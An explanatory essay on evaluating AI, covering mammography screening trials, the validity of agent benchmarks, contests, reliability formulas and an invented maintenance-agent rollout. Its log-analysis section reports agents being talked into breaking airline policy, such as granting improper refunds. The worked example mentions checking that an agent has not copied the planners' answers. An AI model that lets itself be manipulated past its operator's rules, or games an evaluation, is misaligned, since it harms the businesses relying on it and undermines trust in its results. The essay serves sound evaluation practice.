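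Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced readings by 44%. The AI screening improved on readings by two radiologists, a harder standard than the single reader at the American clinics.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't enough. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper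 limit of 1.18 was just within that threshold. AI may reduce interval cancers, but this result doesn't establish that it does.

The share of cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this share rises with every extra cancer found, even a harmless one. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Some of the women with these cancers will have benefited from earlier treatment, and others may have had treatment they didn't need.

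*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more hopeful view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since some small cancers would never have become dangerous. As Sánchez points out, MASAI didn't measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

Even a good trial can miss slow changes in the people who use the software. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors got used to AI that points out growths. When they worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found a growth had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after study, but it suggests the kind of skill loss that Bainbridge predicted.

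### When the software changes faster than the trial

The MASAI trial reported its main result in January 2026, almost five years after its first patient enrolled. It used version 1.7 of the AI software Transpara, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024. Strictly speaking, then, the best evidence for AI in breast screening applies to a version that its maker has already replaced.

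Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an old and a new version of the model on 117,709 stored mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old one. But it did no better on the 200 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, giving the top score to 89 of them compared with the old version's 90. Although these totals were almost the same, 23 interval cancers rose to the top score with the new version and 24 dropped below it.

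So the update mostly improved the software's agreement with radiologists. Version 2.1 also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (31.4%, up from 25.2%). These results don't suggest that version 2.1 would do worse than version 1.7 in a trial like MASAI, but they also don't show that screening would miss fewer cancers.

Trials don't all have to be as slow as MASAI. Their size depends largely on how common the outcome is. The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one-fifth:

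| Rate without the software | Rate with it | People in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 770 |
| 10% | 8% | 6,400 |
| 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.41 per 1,000 | 400,000 |

Testing whether software shortens a common delay could take weeks, but testing for a rare harm requires a very large number of patients and, for cancer, years of follow-up. The MASAI trial was large enough to rule out a big increase in interval cancers but too small to reliably detect a 20% reduction.

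Studies without random assignment cost less than trials and can fill some of the gap. Two such studies of AI screening found 17% and 18% more cancers, and the randomized MASAI trial also found an increase, of 29%. Such studies would be weak evidence alone, but they can add evidence that a trial's result holds in other countries or with other software.

A screening programme also doesn't have to repeat the whole trial for every update. It can run the new version on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes it knows, then use silent mode to check the threshold on current images. After that, it could randomly assign half of the women to the new version and half to the old. Differences in recalls and workload would show within weeks, but an increase in interval cancers could go unnoticed for two years or more. A programme might accept that risk for a modest update, but not for a change that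 removed the last radiologist from the process.

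## How to make tests of AI agents predict performance at work

A company can learn a lot from a silent run or a randomised trial of one AI agent, but it can't run one for every agent on the market or repeat it for every new model. It needs a cheaper test that predicts how those trials would turn out. Tabassi and colleagues list this kind of prediction among the open research needs for AI agents. Without it, anyone who certifies an agent because of its benchmark score has little evidence that the agent will perform well at work.

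### Measuring predictive validity

One way to measure a test's predictive validity is to rank several agents by test score, rank the same agents later by how they did at work, and correlate the two rankings. Suppose a company tests five agents and then uses all of them for six months:

| Agent | Test score | Work accepted by staff | Test rank | Work rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 52% | 1 | 2 |
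| B | 84% | 61% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 79% | 49% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 71% | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 60% | 33% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares the two orders. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four agents differ by one place between the two rankings and the fifth has the same place in both, so the squared differences (d²) sum to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings would give a ρ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1.

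A test can rank agents well and still give inflated scores. These test scores averaged 76%, but staff accepted only 49% of the work. METR's study of software maintainers found a similar gap for AI-written code. An accurate ranking is mostly enough for a buyer choosing between agents, but deciding how many staff to keep also requires accurate scores.

It takes many agents to measure a correlation well. If ρ comes out at 0.7 for ten agents, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 100 agents, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 0.8. Few companies use even ten agents, and they tend to buy the ones with the best scores, so nobody finds out how the low scorers would have done at work. A company with a single agent can still check whether it does well at work on the same kinds of task it did well on in the test.

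Popularity is easier to measure than performance at work, but it is a poor substitute because people also choose agents for their price or convenience. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between benchmark scores and adoption across 50 agents. However, they gave a neutral benchmark score to agents without published benchmarks and no credit for adoption to agents without public code or downloads. Both choices could hide a real relationship.

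### A contest with hidden tasks

A 2025 contest shows how unstable agents' rankings can be. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which agents had to maintain industrial equipment such as chillers by examining sensor data, diagnosing faults and writing work orders. All the agents used the same language model. Teams could change how the agent planned a job in the planning track, and how it carried out a fixed plan in the execution track. Of the 149 registered teams, 24 scored above zero on the public tasks and 11 completed both tracks.

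Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios and revise their agents. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden scenarios, which covered types of equipment that the public ones did not.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |
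| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

The public planning scores ranked the teams in roughly the right order but were 11 points too high. For execution, the public scores were about right on average but useless for ranking the teams. The team with the highest public execution score fell from eight of 11 scenarios to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

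Thirteen teams are too few to show that the execution rankings were unrelated. The tests were also so short that an agent with a true success rate of 55% could easily pass anywhere from three to nine of 11 scenarios by luck. The two rankings might therefore have disagreed even if every agent coped well with new equipment. Sharing a language model probably made the agents more alike, and so harder to rank. Rankings might hold up better for a buyer comparing agents built on different models.

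Luck may also explain part of the 11-point drop in planning. The organisers chose each team's best public attempt, and the best of many attempts is often a lucky one.

The official result also depended on the scoring formula, which gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones. A third measure in the formula hardly counted, because the organisers had left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 variants of the formula, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

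Hidden tasks improve a test because teams can't tune their agents to them. But the 0.69 measures how well one part of a benchmark predicted another, not how well it predicted performance at work. The same organisers wrote both sets of scenarios, and no technician carried out any of the agents' work orders.

### Three tests of transfer

Dhaval Patel of IBM, who led the contest analysis, also led a paper in June 2026 that proposes a remedy. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that developers should stop ranking agents by average score alone and take account of whether their rankings hold up under new conditions. They propose three tests:

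- **New cases of the same kind.** Rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and see whether the order holds on the rest.
- **Different equipment.** Rank them on five groups of tasks and check the order on the sixth, for example by going from chillers to hydraulic pumps.
- **The same request in other words.** Rephrase the request, rename "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06", describe the dates differently or add irrelevant details. An agent that understood the original should do equally well.

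An agent's pass rate can depend heavily on the type of equipment. In one study that the paper cites, an agent's pass rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors. That difference matters for a factory with many motors, but it doesn't show that the ranking of agents would change, since other agents might have dropped just as far.

The paper also makes four predictions, and the researchers promise to publish their position as refuted if the predictions fail. The main one is that the correlation between rankings will be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. The others are that agents in the top three will fall out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits, that agents with higher averages will tend to have less stable results, and that the proposed ranking will produce a different top ten.

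Some of the predictions are too easy to meet. The top ten counts as different if the two lists overlap by less than 85%, measured as the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either. Replacing a single agent is enough, because it lowers the overlap to 9/11, or 82%. A correlation can also fall below 0.85 just because the tests are short. It would be fairer to compare it with the correlation between the original test and a repeat. If a benchmark's rankings correlate at 0.8 when someone reruns it with similar tasks, a correlation of 0.8 on new equipment means that the change of equipment did not make the rankings less consistent.

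The researchers acknowledge that they have no results from real deployments, such as how often operators override an agent. Even if all three tests of transfer went well, they might not show how agents perform in real deployments.

### Tasks that companies pay for

Benchmark builders can make their tasks more realistic by getting them from companies. *AlphaEval*, published in April 2026, contains 94 tasks from seven companies. Its builders spent about a month with each company, met at least weekly and typically revised the tasks three or four times. They spent much of that time finding out what the job involved. One company first said it needed to convert Word documents into a data format, but the work required several stages of reasoning about the schedule and rules of a clinical trial.

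The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so a buyer who looked up only the model's score could have misjudged its performance by about 11 points. The best score in procurement was 88.1, but the best in hiring was only 38.9. In one hiring task, the agent chose six of 24 applicants and was scored on how well its choices matched the company's interview list. Random choices would score 25 on average, but another recruiter might also have scored below 100.

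Claude Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, which could have favoured agents that used it. In a check of 1,000 judgements, it agreed with one human expert 85% of the time and with another 90% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Agents that used Opus 4.6 also got the best results in procurement, where a program checked the main answers, so biased grading is unlikely to explain their whole lead.

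This approach addresses the problem of tests being tidier than the work, but it takes about a month per company and further work later. Several of the companies raised their standards as agents improved, so the scoring had to change too. The benchmark includes no comparison between its scores and how the same agents performed in those seven companies, so how well it predicts performance at work is unknown.

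*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although some of that increase may have come from better software around the model. A buyer's test results can therefore go out of date within months.

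An agent with a success rate of 15.8% would produce about 38 good results and 202 bad ones. A client who couldn't tell them apart would have to check all 240, so the agent wouldn't necessarily save 15.8% of the labour. The rate can also understate an agent's usefulness, because a result that needs half an hour of repair counts as a failure even if it saves a week. Because people judge the results, the index largely avoids automatic graders that accept bad work, but somebody has to pay for the professional's version and for the judging of every new agent. The index also leaves out most of the organisation around the work, because a freelance project comes with its own instructions and files.

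### Reading what the agent did

An agent's log records its instructions, its actions and the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 13 models on a benchmark in which an agent serves airline customers, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the expected answer broke the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

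Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models had therefore met this standard on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. But the researchers had started their search with tasks that nearly every model failed. That method finds unfairly hard tasks but misses unfairly easy ones, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

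Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy, for example by giving an improper refund. That difference would matter to an airline. Anthropic's office shop would likewise have benefited from a test of whether its agent could refuse a discount.

Reading logs helps evaluators find faulty grading and shortcuts, and it can uncover dangerous behaviour. It takes staff time even if an AI model does most of the reading, because people have to decide what to look for and check a sample of the results. Critics object that an AI reader needs its own evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the whole task, and that reading existing logs is cheaper than paying for more runs. Their reply seems right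 for most benchmarks, provided someone checks the AI reader's results against human labels.

### More runs and better use of tasks

A test can't predict workplace results well if its own results change every time. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being compared. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed more than 30,000 attempts from 22 benchmarks, most of them from a set of nine. For ranking models, their formula amounts to:

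reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variation from lasting differences between models. T is the variation from some tasks suiting some models better, S is the variation from some versions of the surrounding software suiting some models better, and E is the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and s versions of the software. Suppose M is 4, T is 10, S is 3 and E is 10. With 50 tasks and two versions of the software, reliability is 0.69. Adding an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.73, because S/s would stay the same. Keeping the 50 tasks but testing four versions of the software would raise it to 0.80.

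The results were similar on the real benchmarks. Even unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the estimated reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

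Reliability limits how high a measured correlation can be:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the workplace measure)

If the true correlation between test performance and performance at work is 1, and the workplace measure has a reliability of 0.8, a test with a reliability of 0.44 will show a correlation of only 0.59. A test with a reliability of 0.75 will show a correlation of 0.77.

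Most buyers choose a finished product that combines a model with its software. Hardy and colleagues found that individual benchmarks already ranked such products very reliably, at 0.94 to 0.99. Adding more tasks of the same kind would therefore help these buyers little, and they should spend the money on tasks closer to their own work. Even when a benchmark ranks products reliably, its scores may be unreliable.

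### What users gain

Even a perfect measure of an agent's output leaves out what happens to the people who use it. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define an AI system's utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal. They propose identifying the people affected and their goals, choosing measures of success, working out how the system might change people's behaviour, and following the results over time.

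Their example is an invented company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that the assistant passes 89% of its tests and that staff finish tickets 32% faster. The company would instead measure results separately for groups such as junior engineers, security engineers and the software's users. Junior engineers might finish sooner but learn less, and the company would find this out only by testing them later without the assistant.

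Of these remedies, only this one can detect extra checking, lost skills and bottlenecks, but it takes months and requires a comparison group.

### How realistic a test can safely be

The more a test resembles real work, the more harm an agent can do during it. An agent with live internet access might place a real order or send a false report through a website whose owner never agreed to take part in a test.

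Testers can give an agent copies of websites, or let it read live pages but block it from sending anything. Both make the test less realistic, since a copied online shop never runs out of stock and nobody replies to a message the agent didn't send. People can't react to an agent's work in silent mode either. To find out how they react, a company eventually has to let them use that work, on a small scale and with someone able to stop the agent.

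### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company that maintains heating and cooling equipment receives 400 fault reports a week. For each report, a planner spends an average of 15 minutes writing a maintenance order, which lists the likely fault, the parts needed and the urgency. A vendor offers an agent that drafts these orders and promises that it will halve the time planners spend on each one. These figures are invented.

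The company first decides to measure mainly how many minutes planners spend on each order, including preparing, checking and rewriting. It also tracks the number of days from report to repair and the share of repairs that need a second visit, currently 12%, because a bad order can send a technician out with the wrong part.

For four weeks the agent runs silently and drafts an order for each of 1,600 reports, while the planners write their own as usual. The agent has no access to the planners' finished orders, and someone reads a sample of its logs to check that it hasn't found a way to copy them.

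About 10% of reports are unusual, for example because the equipment is old and has no manual. The company picks 150 ordinary and 150 unusual reports at random. Two experienced technicians compare the agent's and the planner's orders with what the repair turned out to need, without knowing who wrote which. They accept 86% of the agent's orders for ordinary reports and 50% for unusual ones. In the normal mix of work, that comes to 0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 50%, or 82.4%. They accept 92% of the planners' orders, about ten points more.

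The agent also labels all 60 urgent reports correctly. By the 3/n rule, it could still miss 5% of future urgent reports, so the company leaves decisions about urgency to the planners.

A silent run doesn't measure how long it takes to check a draft, so three planners spend a day working through old reports with the agent's drafts. They need one minute to prepare each report, four to check the draft and 18 to rewrite a bad one. The expected time per order is 1 + 4 + 0.176 × 18, or 8.2 minutes, which is 45% less than now. The company writes down its forecasts, with a probability for each, before anyone uses the agent on live work.

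In the rollout, a computer randomly selects which reports get a draft. It does so after each report arrives, so planners can't hold back certain jobs, as programmers did in METR's second experiment. After eight weeks and 3,200 reports, orders take 10.5 minutes with a draft and 15 without. The agent saves 30% of the time planners spend on orders, or 30 hours a week if every report gets a draft.

The planners accept 80% of the drafts, close to the 82.4% from the silent run. But checking takes six minutes instead of four, because a missed mistake now affects a real customer. Second visits are almost equally common in both groups, at 12.4% and 12.1%. Repairs don't happen any sooner, because most are waiting for parts.

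The company then calculates the error of each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners accept at least 75% of drafts | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Planner time falls by at least 40% | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Second visits rise by less than two points | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
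| Repairs happen at least half a day sooner | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The average error, known as the Brier score, is 0.22. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were barely better than guessing. Four forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster, but they show where this evaluation went wrong. The silent run predicted the quality of the drafts well, but the one-day timing exercise underestimated how long checking would take. If the company had looked into why repairs were late before buying anything, it would have discovered the wait for parts.

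Judging 600 orders twice, at five minutes per judgment, takes 100 hours. The agent's savings cover that in just over three weeks, not counting its fees and the cost of setting up the trial. A smaller company might judge 100 orders and accept a wider margin of error.

After the trial, the company keeps withholding the draft for one report in ten. This provides a comparison group whenever the seller changes the model and keeps the planners in practice. For each new version, the company tests the agent on a fresh sample, writes a new forecast and compares it with the results. One company would need years to collect enough pairs of test scores and workplace results to calculate a useful correlation, but 30 companies that pooled their data could do it much sooner.
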